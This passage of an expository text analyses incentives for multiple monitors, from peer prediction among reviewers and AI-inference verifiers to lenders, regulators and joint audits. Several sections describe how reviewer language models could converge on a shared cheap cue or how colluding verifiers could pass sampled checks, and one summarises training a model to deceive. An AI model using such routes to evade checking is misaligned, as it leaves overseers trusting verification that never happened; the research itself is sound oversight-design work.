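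Suppose both reviewers reject every answer longer than 300 words, and half the answers are that long regardless of quality. Their verdicts match on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule each earns 0.5 per item without doing any work. Careful reviewers keep only 0.13. A would not gain by checking while B judges by length, because A's verdicts would then match B's half the time on both shared and unrelated items. In this example, reviewers keep more by both using the same effortless cue than by checking, as long as the cue singles out between 7% and 93% of items.

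Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every scheme that calculates payments from the reviewers' reports alone and doesn't rely on knowing in advance how careful verdicts would be distributed. Suppose reviewers can observe, without effort, a cue that follows the same statistical pattern across items and reviewers as careful verdicts do. The scheme must pay the same for reports of either, so reviewers all prefer to report the cue and avoid the effort of checking.

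So every such scheme fails in some settings, though not in all. A client who knows that about 10% of items are faulty would notice if reviewers rejected half of them, but not if reviewers followed a cue that happened to single out 10%. Those reviewers would earn 0.18 each without checking anything. They don't need to agree on a cue in advance, because language models trained on similar data may well respond to the same surface features without communicating.

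### Occasional comparison with the truth

A client can remove the ambiguity by having a trusted evaluator judge some of the items. A teaching assistant can mark a few peer-graded essays, and a company can pay an expert to re-examine some of its model's answers. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using such spot checks. In the first, the client pays reviewers according to how their judgments compare with the trusted verdict on spot-checked items, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. In the second, the client uses peer prediction to set the pay for items that nobody spot-checks.

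To see the difference, suppose the trusted evaluator is always right and the client applies the Dasgupta-Ghosh subtraction to spot checks too. A careful reviewer then earns 0.18 per spot-checked item, and one who goes by length earns 0. With a fixed payment on the other items, a reviewer checks when

0.18s > 0.05, that is, when s > 0.28,

where s is the share of items that the client spot-checks. What the other reviewers do makes no difference, so checking is a dominant choice.

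With peer prediction on the items that aren't spot-checked, careful reviewers earn 0.18 on every item and keep 0.13 after costs. Reviewers who all go by length earn nothing on spot-checked items and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.5(1 − s) on average. Honest reviewing becomes the better-paid equilibrium only when s reaches 0.74, but going by length remains an equilibrium until s passes 0.81. Adding peer prediction therefore more than doubles the number of spot checks needed and gives a weaker guarantee.

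Multiplying the rewards widens the gap.

| Size of rewards | Spot checks needed with fixed pay otherwise | Spot checks needed with peer prediction otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 28% | 74% |
| 10 times larger | 2.8% | 65% |
| 100 times larger | 0.28% | 64% |

Larger rewards make a rare spot check matter more, but they also raise what reviewers earn by following the shared cue. Gao and colleagues explain that peer prediction can only motivate reviewers as a group. Spot checks must therefore give each reviewer a reason to stop following the cue even when the others still follow it. With a fixed payment, a reviewer's incentives don't depend on what the other reviewers do.

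Their result holds if following the low-effort cue would be an equilibrium, and would pay every reviewer at least as well as honest checking, even if checking took no effort and the client made no spot checks. The combined scheme then never needs fewer spot checks than a scheme with fixed pay. The length cue meets this condition because it pays 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest checking. A cue that singled out only 1% of items would fail it, because it would pay about 0.02. Peer prediction would then pay more for honest checking than for following that cue, without any spot checks.

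Gao and colleagues think clients can rarely count on the cue being this poor, since reviewers could base their verdicts on something as arbitrary as an item's name and split the items evenly. With an evenly split cue and spot-check payments like those in the example, every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that needs no prior knowledge of the verdicts meets the condition. For schemes that also ask reviewers to predict one another's reports, they had to add a technical requirement on how the scheme scores predictions.

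Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checking as very wasteful. The table suggests why the two papers differ. At low rewards, a client would have to recheck more than a quarter of the items, while at high rewards rechecking a few would be enough. Gao and colleagues assume that the client doesn't mind how much reward it gives out, which suits grades and badges better than wages. In the example, the average spot-check payment only has to cover the cost of checking, but with rewards 10 times larger, a careful reviewer would receive a reward of 10 about once every 200 items and nothing from spot checks in between. People who dislike risk would want extra pay to accept that.

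Arranging reviewers in layers is another way to need fewer trusted verdicts. Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed this for students who grade one another's work. The teacher's spot checks motivate the top layer, and peer prediction motivates the layers below. If the incentive at the top is strong enough, honest grading is the only equilibrium. Every student has to know which layer they are in. As with Eyal Winter's unequal bonuses, one group has its own reason to work, and everyone else can count on that group.

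### Comparing reports of a computation

*It Takes Two* (2024) applies peer prediction to the verifier's dilemma in networks where no party has the authority to decide which reports are right. Each verifier reports that a computation is honest, contains a planted flag of a particular type, or is dishonest. A table sets the payment for every pair of reports, and each verifier receives the average payment from comparing its report with all the others. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, there is a table that makes honest checking profitable and makes both misreporting and reporting without checking unprofitable.

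In a simplified version, checks are perfect and cost 4, one type of flag appears in a fifth of the computations, and there is no real cheating. The table shows one verifier's payment.

| | The other reports "honest" | The other reports "flag" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier reports "honest" | 5 | −25 |
| Verifier reports "flag" | −5 | 5 |

If the other verifier is careful, checking earns 5 − 4 = 1, while reporting "honest" without checking earns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 = −1. But the proof covers only the case where the others are careful. If both report "honest" without checking, each earns 5 for no work, and neither gains by changing. In this simplified case, blind approval is an equilibrium under any payment table that meets the designers' requirements, because two matching reports of "honest" must pay more than a check costs. In the Proof-of-Learning system, by contrast, the provider reveals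 the flags after the verifiers report, which exposes blind approval even when every verifier does it.

The basic model in *It Takes Two* assumes that honest work always looks honest, and that verifiers miss flags or cheating independently and at known rates. The payments still work if these rates are slightly wrong or if a few verifiers misbehave. The number of misbehaving verifiers they can tolerate depends on the smallest profit or loss that separates honest from dishonest behaviour, divided by twice the largest payment or penalty. That ratio is 1/50 in the example, so a group of 101 verifiers could include two that misbehave. The result covers colluders only if each still judges by its own observations. Colluders who share what they have seen can gain by giving the same report even when their observations differ, and the paper leaves that problem to future work.

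Blind approval is harder in *VeriLLM* (2025), because a verifier must submit evidence of its work along with its verdict. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which *VeriLLM* estimates takes about 1% of the computation needed to generate the text. It then publishes a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers before seeing the provider's, and must reveal its values for a random sample of them. If 10% of a verifier's numbers are wrong, 44 random samples will include at least one wrong number about 99% of the time. A verifier that made up all its numbers would almost certainly lose its deposit. Two verifiers that secretly shared one computation could still both pass this check.

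Different computers round numbers differently, so the comparison has to allow for small errors. *VeriLLM* assumes that these errors are limited and tests this on one model with 7 billion parameters. When an Apple machine and an Nvidia graphics card ran the same model, about 35% of 3,584 numbers matched exactly and almost all the rest were close. When one of them ran a compressed version instead, fewer than 1% matched exactly.

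On collusion, *VeriLLM* assumes that most verifiers across the network are honest, though not necessarily most of those assigned to a task. If 30% of a large network were dishonest, they would form the majority of a randomly chosen group of three about 22% of the time. A provider whose result is rejected can therefore appeal to a larger group, and verifiers who wrongly rejected it lose their deposits. *VeriLLM* claims that one round of appeal is enough to make honest voting the only Nash equilibrium. But a provider has no reason to appeal against a wrongful approval, so protection against blind approval has to come mainly from the sampled numbers. An honest verifier that finds an error can also submit a mathematical proof of it.

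### Evidence from people and language models

Experiments on peer prediction with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues list three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one, which Gao ran with other co-authors in 2014, in which they settled on uninformative reports. This summary covers what participants reported, not how carefully they looked, so it provides little evidence about effort. Gao and colleagues also report that a peer-grading system worked well in a large class over three years when it spot-checked some of the grading and gave a fixed reward for the rest.

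Researchers have begun to use peer prediction with language models, where the reward is a training signal instead of money. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model, the expert, predict other models' answers. If the expert gives another model's answer a 10% probability at first and 40% after reading the answer under review, the score is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4. The score is 0 if the probability doesn't change and negative if it falls.

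Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. This training worked better than training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. An evaluation takes 20 to 80 GPU hours with peer prediction, compared with 10 to 30 with a direct judge.

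These results are encouraging for items that no trusted evaluator can judge, since those items cannot be spot-checked. The paper also proves that if all the models share prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest reward. But in the proof each model has a single private answer, which it either reports or distorts, so the low-effort cues that Gao and colleagues describe do not arise. The theorems do not cover collusion either.

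The training experiment gave the models little opportunity to settle on a shared cue. Only one of the four models that supplied answers was instructed to deceive, and the researchers collected the scored answers before the retraining began. A harder test would let all the models keep adapting to one another's reports and would penalize longer reasoning, so that they would gain from any shared shortcut they found.

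## Two lenders monitoring one borrower

Lenders lose money when a borrower hides its profit, because it then repays less, whereas reviewers who all follow the same cue lose nothing when a fault gets through. But if two lenders monitor the same borrower, each pays for its own monitoring and shares what it recovers with the other. Economists call this common agency, in which several parties (the principals) deal with one agent and each sets its own terms. A bank with two regulators is another example.

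In Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, two lenders each supply half the money for a project. Only the borrower sees the profit, θ. Each lender k then chooses a monitoring effort pₖ between 0 and 1, which covers anything that brings hidden income to light and gets it paid, such as audits and lawsuits. Together they recover a share of the profit equal to

q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

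The last term reflects duplicated work. If both efforts are 0.5, the lenders recover 75% of the profit, not 100%. They split this equally, and each can also collect a payment tₖ directly from the borrower. With C(pₖ) as the cost of monitoring, a lender's payoff is

tₖ + qθ/2 − C(pₖ).

The borrower keeps the rest of the profit. Khalil and colleagues compare three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Payments from the borrower | Monitoring |
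| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged lenders | Set jointly | Set jointly |
| Coordinated monitoring | Each lender sets its own | Joint, with the cost split equally |
| Separate monitoring | Each lender sets its own | Each lender chooses its own, unseen by the other |

### Free riding when payments are fixed

A simplified example with fixed payments isolates the effect of free riding. Suppose the profit is 1 and an effort of p costs p². If the lenders merge and each chooses effort p, they recover 2p − p² and spend 2p², leaving 2p − 3p². This is highest at p = 1/3, where they recover 56% of the profit.

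Now suppose the lenders choose separately. More effort by lender 1 raises the share recovered at a rate of 1 − p₂, and lender 1 receives half of the increase. It stops when this equals the cost of a little more effort:

(1 − p₂)/2 = 2p₁.

The same holds for lender 2, so both choose 0.2 and they recover only 36%. After costs, the pair gets 0.28 instead of 0.33.

This example shows free riding but not multiple equilibria. Lender 1's best effort is (1 − p₂)/4, so the efforts are strategic substitutes, and the only equilibrium is for each lender to exert effort 0.2.

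Coordinating the monitoring would be enough to solve the problem here. Each lender would bear half the cost and receive half the benefit, so both would want the same effort as merged lenders. But in the full model, coordinated lenders monitor more than merged ones because they also compete through the payments.

### Why coordinated lenders monitor more

A lender that doesn't know the profit can offer the borrower a menu where higher payments come with lighter monitoring. A borrower with a high profit has more to lose from monitoring, so it chooses to pay more. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2004), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of managers who cut the dividend and blame bad business, but plan to spend the money on perks. The cut may prompt shareholders to look more closely at the accounts, which makes the perks harder to obtain.

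Close monitoring of borrowers that claim a low profit therefore discourages richer borrowers from making the same claim. Merged lenders increase monitoring until the extra cost equals the value of this deterrence. In a numerical example by Khalil and colleagues, an effort of p costs p²/2, and each unit of extra recovery is worth 0.5 in deterrence. Since one lender's effort raises recovery at a rate of 1 − p, merged lenders choose

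p = 0.5(1 − p), so p = 1/3.

Suppose the lenders now coordinate their monitoring but write separate menus. Lender 1 can lead the borrower to choose closer monitoring by accepting a lower payment when monitoring is close. Lender 2's menu also lowers the borrower's payment when monitoring is close, so lender 2 bears part of the cost of persuading the borrower to accept more monitoring.

For lender 1, this help exactly offsets the half of the recovered income that goes to lender 2. Lender 1 gets the full value of the deterrence but pays only half the cost of the monitoring, so it wants

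p/2 = 0.5(1 − p), so p = 1/2.

The lenders now recover 75% through monitoring instead of 56%. But lender 2 does the same to lender 1, and both end up worse off than if they had merged, because their monitoring costs rise more (from 0.11 to 0.25) than the income the borrower keeps falls (from 0.22 to 0.13). Khalil and colleagues conclude that lenders who share a monitor should limit side deals with the borrower. In a syndicated loan, where several banks lend together, the lead bank does this.

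### Separate monitoring and its many equilibria

When neither lender can see the other's effort, each can base its menu only on its own monitoring. The borrower then chooses one option from each menu, and these choices link the two efforts. If lender 1 monitors more, less hidden income is left for lender 2 to find. The borrower therefore minds lender 2's monitoring less and accepts more of it in return for a lower payment. So when the two efforts duplicate each other, they rise together, although lender 2's rises by less than lender 1's.

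Let r be the increase in lender 2's effort for each unit of increase in lender 1's. In the numerical example, an equilibrium with positive monitoring satisfies

p = (1 − p)[0.5(1 + r) − 0.5θ(1 − r)].

If r were 1, each lender would choose 1/2, as under coordinated monitoring. If r were 0 and the profit were 0.5, each would choose 0.2. The true value lies between these extremes and depends on the menus, which depend on what each lender expects of the other.

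Khalil and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, a continuous range of equilibria exists. If 0.5 is the lowest possible profit in the example, each lender's effort at that profit can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, which includes the merged level of 1/3. In the low equilibria, each lender monitors little because it expects the other to do the same, while in the high ones each expects the other to monitor a lot.

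In all these equilibria, the lenders monitor less than they would under the coordinated arrangement. In some, they also monitor less than under the merged arrangement at every level of profit. In none do they monitor more than under the merged arrangement at every level, provided the distribution of profits meets a condition that holds in the example. Monitoring also falls as profits rise and stops completely above some level, where the lenders collect a fixed payment, as they would on an ordinary debt.

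The lenders would earn more by merging, so from their standpoint they under-check in the low equilibria. The ranking of equilibria reverses when the borrower's payoff is also counted, because monitoring in this model only moves a given profit from the borrower to the lenders. The three parties' combined payoff is therefore highest when the lenders monitor least. This does not apply when monitors' checks on an AI system prevent real damage.

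In a footnote, Khalil and colleagues consider what would happen if one lender's monitoring made the other's more effective, with q = p₁ + p₂ + p₁p₂. They say, but do not prove, that closer monitoring by lender 1 would then make lender 2's monitoring more costly to the borrower, so the borrower would choose less of it. The lenders' efforts would become strategic substitutes, and the lenders would monitor even less and leave a wider range of profits unmonitored.

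### Two regulators of one firm

Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, reach a different conclusion about separate monitors. In their model, a firm's manager can work to reduce a project's cost or inflate the cost and pocket the difference (which they call self-dealing). The regulators can both set a cost target and monitor for self-dealing.

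If the regulators know the firm's basic costs, they don't need to monitor. They can let the firm keep whatever it saves, so that it gains nothing by inflating its costs. This works even if the regulators don't coordinate. The problem arises when only the firm knows its basic costs.

In the paper's main example, the regulators recover a share p₁p₂ of the pocketed money, so neither can recover anything alone. The table applies the paper's formulas to firms whose basic costs are spread evenly over a range of 0.5, and shows the results for a firm whose costs are 0.3 above the lowest.

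| Arrangement | Share recovered | Self-dealing | Effort to reduce costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One regulator | 0% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Two, fully coordinated | 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Two, only monitoring and cost targets coordinated | 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Two, payments and monitoring separate | 30–60% | 0–0.15 | 0.40–0.55 |

Full coordination gives the best overall result, although it involves the least monitoring of the three arrangements with two regulators. Regulators that don't coordinate monitor more but also set looser cost targets, so the firm works less to reduce its costs.

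The last row describes only equilibria in which the regulators monitor. Caro Burnett and Carrasco mention but set aside another equilibrium, which always exists, in which each regulator does nothing because it expects the other to do nothing. Separate regulators may therefore monitor more than coordinated ones, or they may not monitor at all.

How easily two regulators would get stuck at zero effort depends on the cost of starting. Suppose, to simplify, that payments are fixed, the regulators share a recoverable sum of 1 equally, and an effort of p costs p⁴/4, as in Caro Burnett and Carrasco's example. Regulator 1's best effort is then the cube root of p₂/2, where p₂ is the effort it expects from regulator 2. If it expects 0.01, it chooses 0.17. Regulator 2's best reply to that is 0.44, and the efforts keep climbing towards 0.71. Expecting even a little effort from the other regulator is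 enough to escape from zero because the first bit of monitoring costs almost nothing. If starting required a fixed expense, such as hiring inspectors, each regulator would need to expect more from the other, and there would be a tipping point above zero, as in Game 2.

Caro Burnett and Carrasco give two reasons why their separate monitors monitor more than those of Khalil and colleagues. One regulator's monitoring makes the other's more effective, and the regulators can also set cost targets. In a footnote, Khalil and colleagues say they expect such complementarity to reduce monitoring, which casts doubt on the first reason, so the cost targets probably matter more. Monitoring discourages self-dealing, which makes it easier for the firm to reduce its costs, and each regulator counts this as a further benefit of monitoring. However, the models also differ in who can recover money, which makes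 them harder to compare. A single lender can do so in Khalil and colleagues' model, while Caro Burnett and Carrasco's requires both regulators.

### Legislators who audit the same agency

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, examines two legislators who want an agency to carry out a project cheaply. The legislators can't tell how much of the cost was unavoidable. Either can pay for an audit that may reveal this, and both learn whatever it finds. They want the same things from the agency, so disagreement between them can't explain any lack of oversight.

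Suppose the information is worth 10 to each legislator and audits always succeed. If an audit costs less than 10, one legislator pays for it, which is best for the pair. If it costs between 10 and 20, neither pays, although the pair would gain from it. If it costs more than 20, it costs more than it is worth to the pair.

An audit costing 4 gives the same payoffs as Game 1, where the legislators could also fail by choosing at random. Gailmard assumes they settle on the equilibrium that is best for them jointly, so his finding that oversight is sometimes efficient depends on the legislators having a way to decide who audits.

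If each audit succeeds only 80% of the time, the first audit is worth 8 to each legislator and the second adds 1.6, as in the imperfect version of Game 1.

| Cost of an audit | Audits made | Best number for the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.2 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 to 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 16 | 0 | 0 |

Oversight is efficient in the first, third and last rows and too low in the other two. Gailmard proves that making audits more reliable widens the range of costs at which legislators audit too little. A more reliable audit is worth more to both legislators, but the one that pays for it considers only its own gain.

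Better audits can leave the legislators worse off overall. Suppose an audit costs 2. At a success rate of 70%, a second audit is worth 2.1 to the legislator who does it, so both audit and their combined gain is 14.2. At 75%, the second audit is worth only 1.9, so one legislator stops and the combined gain falls to 13.

Giving legislators more responsibility for oversight, for example by putting them on special oversight committees, also widens the range of costs at which they do too little. A private reward, such as publicity for exposing waste, can make an audit worthwhile to the legislator who conducts it. Reducing the cost of audits can also help. The US Congress greatly expanded its committee staff in 1946, partly to increase oversight, and Gailmard suggests this may have been a response to this problem.

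### Making effort verifiable

The model of Khalil and colleagues suggests that monitors will check more if they can verify one another's efforts, but letting only one monitor see the other's effort is not enough. In the example with fixed payments, if lender 2 sees lender 1's effort before choosing its own, lender 1 leaves work to lender 2, as the first mover does in Varian's total-effort task, and cuts its effort from 0.2 to 0.14. Lender 2 raises its effort only to 0.21, and together they recover 33% of the profit, less than when neither could see the other's effort.

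Verification helps when the lenders can make commitments that depend on it. If each promises to match the other's effort, and can check that the other has done so, neither can save money by leaving work to the other. Each then wants an effort of 1/3, as merged lenders would. Khalil and colleagues include a similar commitment in their coordinated arrangement, which requires each lender to raise its effort whenever the agreed total rises.

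When the lenders also set separate payments, the same commitment pushes monitoring above what a single owner would choose, which can cost them more than free riding does. In the numerical example, the lenders' combined loss from monitoring costs and income left with the borrower is 0.375 when they coordinate monitoring. When they monitor separately, Khalil and colleagues calculate a loss below 0.356 in one equilibrium where low profits are common, but the loss can approach 0.5 where profits are usually higher, because the lenders hardly monitor.

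Organisations paid fixed fees to check an AI system have no such payments to compete over. Verifiable commitments should reduce free riding among them without causing excessive checking, but should raise checking only to the level that suits the monitors themselves.

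## Two audit firms signing one company's accounts

Two audit firms can verify each other's effort more easily than two lenders can, because each can read the other's files. An audit firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to mislead investors. Usually only one firm does this. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) defines a joint audit as one in which two or more independent firms plan the work together, divide it, review each other's part and sign a single opinion for which they are jointly liable. This differs from a double audit, in which two firms each carry out the whole audit.

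Suppose a careful firm finds 80% of the misstatements in whatever it examines. Two independent full audits would then find 96%, at twice the cost of one. In a joint audit, the two firms divide the detailed work and review each other's parts. If each review catches 30% of what the other firm missed, the joint audit finds 86%. A review catches less than a second audit would because the reviewer mostly reads evidence that the first firm chose to collect. Large audit firms also have their own partners review each other's work, so a company might get some of the extra 6 percentage points without hiring a second firm.

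### The rules in France and Denmark

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966, and extended the rule in 1984 to all companies that prepare group accounts. Its parliament wanted to reduce the risk that a single auditor would collude with the company's managers, according to *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021). Denmark had a similar rule for listed and state-owned companies. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues date it to 1930, while *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, a paper from the French audit regulator H2A, gives 1973 for listed companies.

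Audit networks tried to get around the rule in both countries in the 1980s, according to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*. In 1993 an official French report found that both auditors belonged to the same network at a fifth of the country's 100 largest companies. The profession then banned the practice. Since 2007 a French professional standard has also required the two firms to divide the work evenly and review each other's part.

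Denmark never set a minimum share of the work for either firm. In half of the companies in a Danish study of 2002 data, one firm did at least 80% of the audit. Danes came to use the term "lunch auditor" for one who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed the opinion. H2A says such extreme cases were apparently not widespread.

In 2001 the Danish parliament voted to end the two-auditor requirement, and from 2005 companies could choose a single auditor. The official reasons were unnecessary cost and the belief that one auditor gets a better overall view. In 2005, 68% of listed companies had a single auditor, and by 2019, 98% did. This is good evidence that companies preferred one auditor, but it does not show that the second was useless to investors. Even if the second auditor helped investors, dropping it would save the company money and its managers would face fewer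 questions.

### When a second firm weakens the evidence

Free riding can weaken a joint audit even when both firms do substantial work, not only when one is a lunch auditor. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modelled the precision of the evidence each firm gathers. They assume that a big firm can add precision more cheaply than a small one and bears a larger share of the damage from a missed misstatement, such as lawsuits and lost reputation.

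They find that two big firms together gather evidence as precise as one big firm would alone, and charge less for it. A big firm and a small firm together gather less precise evidence than the big firm would alone, because each does less work and relies on the other. The mixed pair matters most for policy, since the European Commission proposed such pairs in 2010 to help smaller firms compete.

An invented example with the same two assumptions produces the same pattern. Let Q be the total precision of the evidence, from 0 to 1. A misstatement goes unnoticed with probability (1 − Q)² and then costs the auditors 10 between them. Supplying precision q costs a big firm 2.5q² and a small firm 5q², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A firm that bears a share s of the loss adds precision until the fall in its expected loss equals the cost of a little more:

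20s(1 − Q) = 5q for a big firm, and 20s(1 − Q) = 10q for a small one.

A big firm working alone bears the whole loss, so 20(1 − Q) = 5Q, which gives Q = 0.8. The table compares this with two big firms that each bear half the loss and with a mixed pair in which the big firm bears 60%.

| | Precision from each firm | Total precision | Misstatements missed | Cost of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
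| One big firm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4% | 1.6 |
| Two big firms | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.8 |
| One big, one small | 0.57 and 0.19 | 0.76 | 5.7% | 1.0 |

Bearing only half the loss halves a big firm's incentive to work, but a firm that does half the work also stops before extra precision becomes expensive. With two equally efficient firms, these effects cancel out. In the mixed pair, the small firm bears 40% of the loss but produces only half as much precision as the big firm would for the same incentive, so total precision falls. If the small firm did nothing and the big firm still bore 60% of the loss, the big firm would supply a precision of 0.71 instead of 0.57.

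Like the example of lenders who receive fixed payments, this one has only one equilibrium. The firms' pessimism about each other does not cause the mixed pair's weaker evidence, so reassuring them would not improve it.

The result depends on the firms splitting a fixed loss. If each firm lost the full 10 when they missed a misstatement, perhaps because a scandal would ruin both reputations, the mixed pair would reach a precision of 0.86 and miss 2% of misstatements, half as many as the big firm alone. A second signature may therefore weaken the audit when the firms share one penalty but strengthen it when each bears the full penalty.

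A later model by Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021) is more favourable to joint audits. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm that benefits from joint audits, quotes their conclusion that joint audits can be better and cheaper than single audits if the firms' synergies are large enough. They too find that free riding is most likely when the auditors are dissimilar. In that case, giving more of the work to the firm with greater expertise can raise quality and reduce costs, but an uneven split can be harmful if both firms are experts.

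### Audit quality with one firm and with two

Most of the studies that Dijkgraaf and colleagues reviewed found no effect of joint audits on quality, and most found higher fees. The table gives the results from Denmark and two other comparisons. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen studied the longer Danish period, and Holm and Thinggaard studied the shorter one.

| Companies and years | Comparison | Audit quality with two firms | Fees with two firms |
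| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, 2002–2010 | Listed non-financial companies before and after the change | No clear difference in abnormal accruals | 10–25% higher, fading after three years |
| Denmark, 2005–2008 | One big firm against pairs with one or two big firms | No clear difference in abnormal accruals; most finance directors perceived none | No general difference |
| France, Italy and the UK, 2007–2011 | Companies in France against the other two countries | No clear difference in abnormal accruals | About 40% higher |
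| Sweden, 2001–2007 | Companies that chose two auditors against those with one | Lower abnormal accruals, more cautious accounts, better credit ratings | Higher |

The Danish results show neither the improvement that supporters of joint audits expected nor the decline that Deng and colleagues predict for mixed pairs. The higher fees also seem to contradict the model, which predicts that two big firms will charge less than one. But the model leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two teams, and *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* acknowledges that this cost could outweigh the savings.

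Higher fees do not show that the firms worked harder. Some of the money pays for meetings and duplicated steps, and some may compensate each firm for the risk of being liable for the other's mistakes. Auditors also sometimes do extra work without charging for it.

### What abnormal accruals can miss

Nobody outside the audit can see how many misstatements the auditors missed, so most of these studies measure abnormal accruals instead. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it brings in. If a company reports a profit of 100 but has received only 80 in cash because some customers have not yet paid, its accruals are 20. If a statistical model based on similar companies predicts 12, the remaining 8 are abnormal. Researchers treat large abnormal accruals as a sign that managers manipulated profit and the auditors allowed it.

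Each step in this reasoning can fail. The model may predict badly, unusual accruals can have legitimate causes, and a company with honest managers will have low abnormal accruals even if its auditors check very little. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues say these models have limited power to detect manipulation. A second firm that prevented one large fraud every few years might barely change average abnormal accruals.

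The auditors' own warnings, such as a statement that a company may not survive, reflect their decisions more directly. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found no joint-audit study that used these warnings, mainly because they are rare in the small markets where researchers can study joint audits.

The comparisons may also reflect differences between the companies, not just the number of auditors. In Sweden, companies chose how many auditors to have. Those with good accounts may have hired two to reassure investors, and would have scored well with one. Swedish minority shareholders with enough votes can also ask the authorities to appoint a second auditor, so some companies with two may have had unusually watchful owners. Careful audit firms may also prefer low-risk clients, which would make their audits look better than they are.

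In France, every company that prepares group accounts must have two auditors, so researchers can compare these companies only with companies abroad. French auditors also serve fixed six-year terms and face restrictions on selling other services to the companies they audit. A comparison with Italy or the UK cannot separate the effects of these other rules from the effect of a second auditor.

Denmark's change is the best of these opportunities because the same companies appear before and after it, but the companies still chose when to drop their second auditor. The EU also required listed companies to adopt international accounting standards for group accounts from 2005, which can change accruals even if the audit stays the same. And if many Danish second auditors were doing little by then, their removal is weak evidence about the effect of removing one that did 40% of the work.

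An experiment with Dutch auditors avoids these selection problems. Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe a study in which Hoos and colleagues asked senior auditors and partners from one large firm to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some did so as part of a joint audit, some expected a review within their own firm, and some expected no review. Those who expected an internal review were the most sceptical, and those in the joint audit were the least.

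All three groups considered about the same number of facts and took about the same time, so the joint auditors apparently gathered as much information but judged it less critically. Hoos and colleagues suggest that sharing the consequences with another firm weakened the auditors' sense of accountability, which fits diffusion of responsibility. But joint audits are rare in the Netherlands, and auditors who are used to them might respond differently. The experiment also does not show how many misstatements a real pair would find after reviewing each other's files.

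### Independence, review and competition

Supporters of joint audits argue that two firms can stand up to a client more easily than one. Their best-known example is Vivendi Universal, a French media group. In the early 2000s, one of its auditors, Arthur Andersen, stayed silent about an irregularity in the group's accounting for its acquisition of the broadcaster BSkyB. The smaller joint auditor, Salustro Reydel, disclosed it with the support of the financial market authorities. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues see this as evidence that joint liability gives auditors a strong incentive to reveal wrongdoing.

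The case shows that a second auditor can report what the first has let pass, as one monitor does in Game 3, but it does not show how often this happens. A second auditor also lets managers shop for the more convenient opinion, and two firms competing for the client's future business may both try to please it. During Denmark's transition, companies with joint audits bought less non-audit work from their auditors, which weakens one reason for auditors to be lenient. But this may be because companies that cared about independence were more likely to keep both firms.

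The main support for mutual review comes from the French regulator, which says that reviewing each other's work makes auditors more willing to raise challenges, and that France has had relatively few accounting scandals. But the regulator has not measured the effect of joint audits on quality, and countries differ in many things that affect the number of scandals. Big audit firms in France mostly say that joint audits lower quality, while most second-tier firms say that they raise it, and each view matches the interests of the firms that hold it.

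The evidence on competition is somewhat better. Four networks, the Big 4 (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), dominate auditing worldwide. In 2018 they held 55% of the audits of French listed companies, banks and insurers, compared with an EU average of 70%. They earned 72% of the revenue from these audits in France and 90% across the EU. After Denmark dropped its two-auditor requirement, their share of clients rose. However, Dijkgraaf and colleagues conclude that the French rule probably preserved only one additional major firm, Mazars, and that the largest companies tend to hire two of the Big 4 anyway. More competition does not necessarily produce better audits either, and academics they consulted knew of no evidence that it does.

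### Dividing the work and the blame

France discourages each firm from leaving the work to the other by making both firms' contributions visible. Both firms must understand the company, assess the main risks and agree on a plan. They then divide the detailed procedures and review each other's work, and each must keep evidence of its review on file. Inspectors check the files and use the following guide to the division of hours and fees.

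| Larger firm's share | How the regulator treats it |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 60% | Presumed balanced |
| 60–70% | No presumption either way |
| Above 70% but below 90% | Presumed unbalanced; the firms must justify it |
| 90% or more | Always unbalanced |

The rule makes it hard for one firm to do almost nothing, and the regulator says the vast majority of French joint audits are now balanced. But the circuit-board experiment suggested that hours worked do not show how carefully people check. The duty to document the review should help more, because an inspector can ask what the second firm questioned and what happened as a result.

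An even split of the work between the two firms may not be best. In a study of French companies from 2009 to 2012, Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß found that a more even split was associated with higher fees and lower audit quality, again measured by abnormal accruals. They suggest free riding or difficulty coordinating as possible reasons. Danish studies found the opposite for fees. Among large companies, audits in which both firms had a significant share cost less than audits dominated by one firm, and a big and a small firm splitting the work very unevenly cost more than a single big firm.

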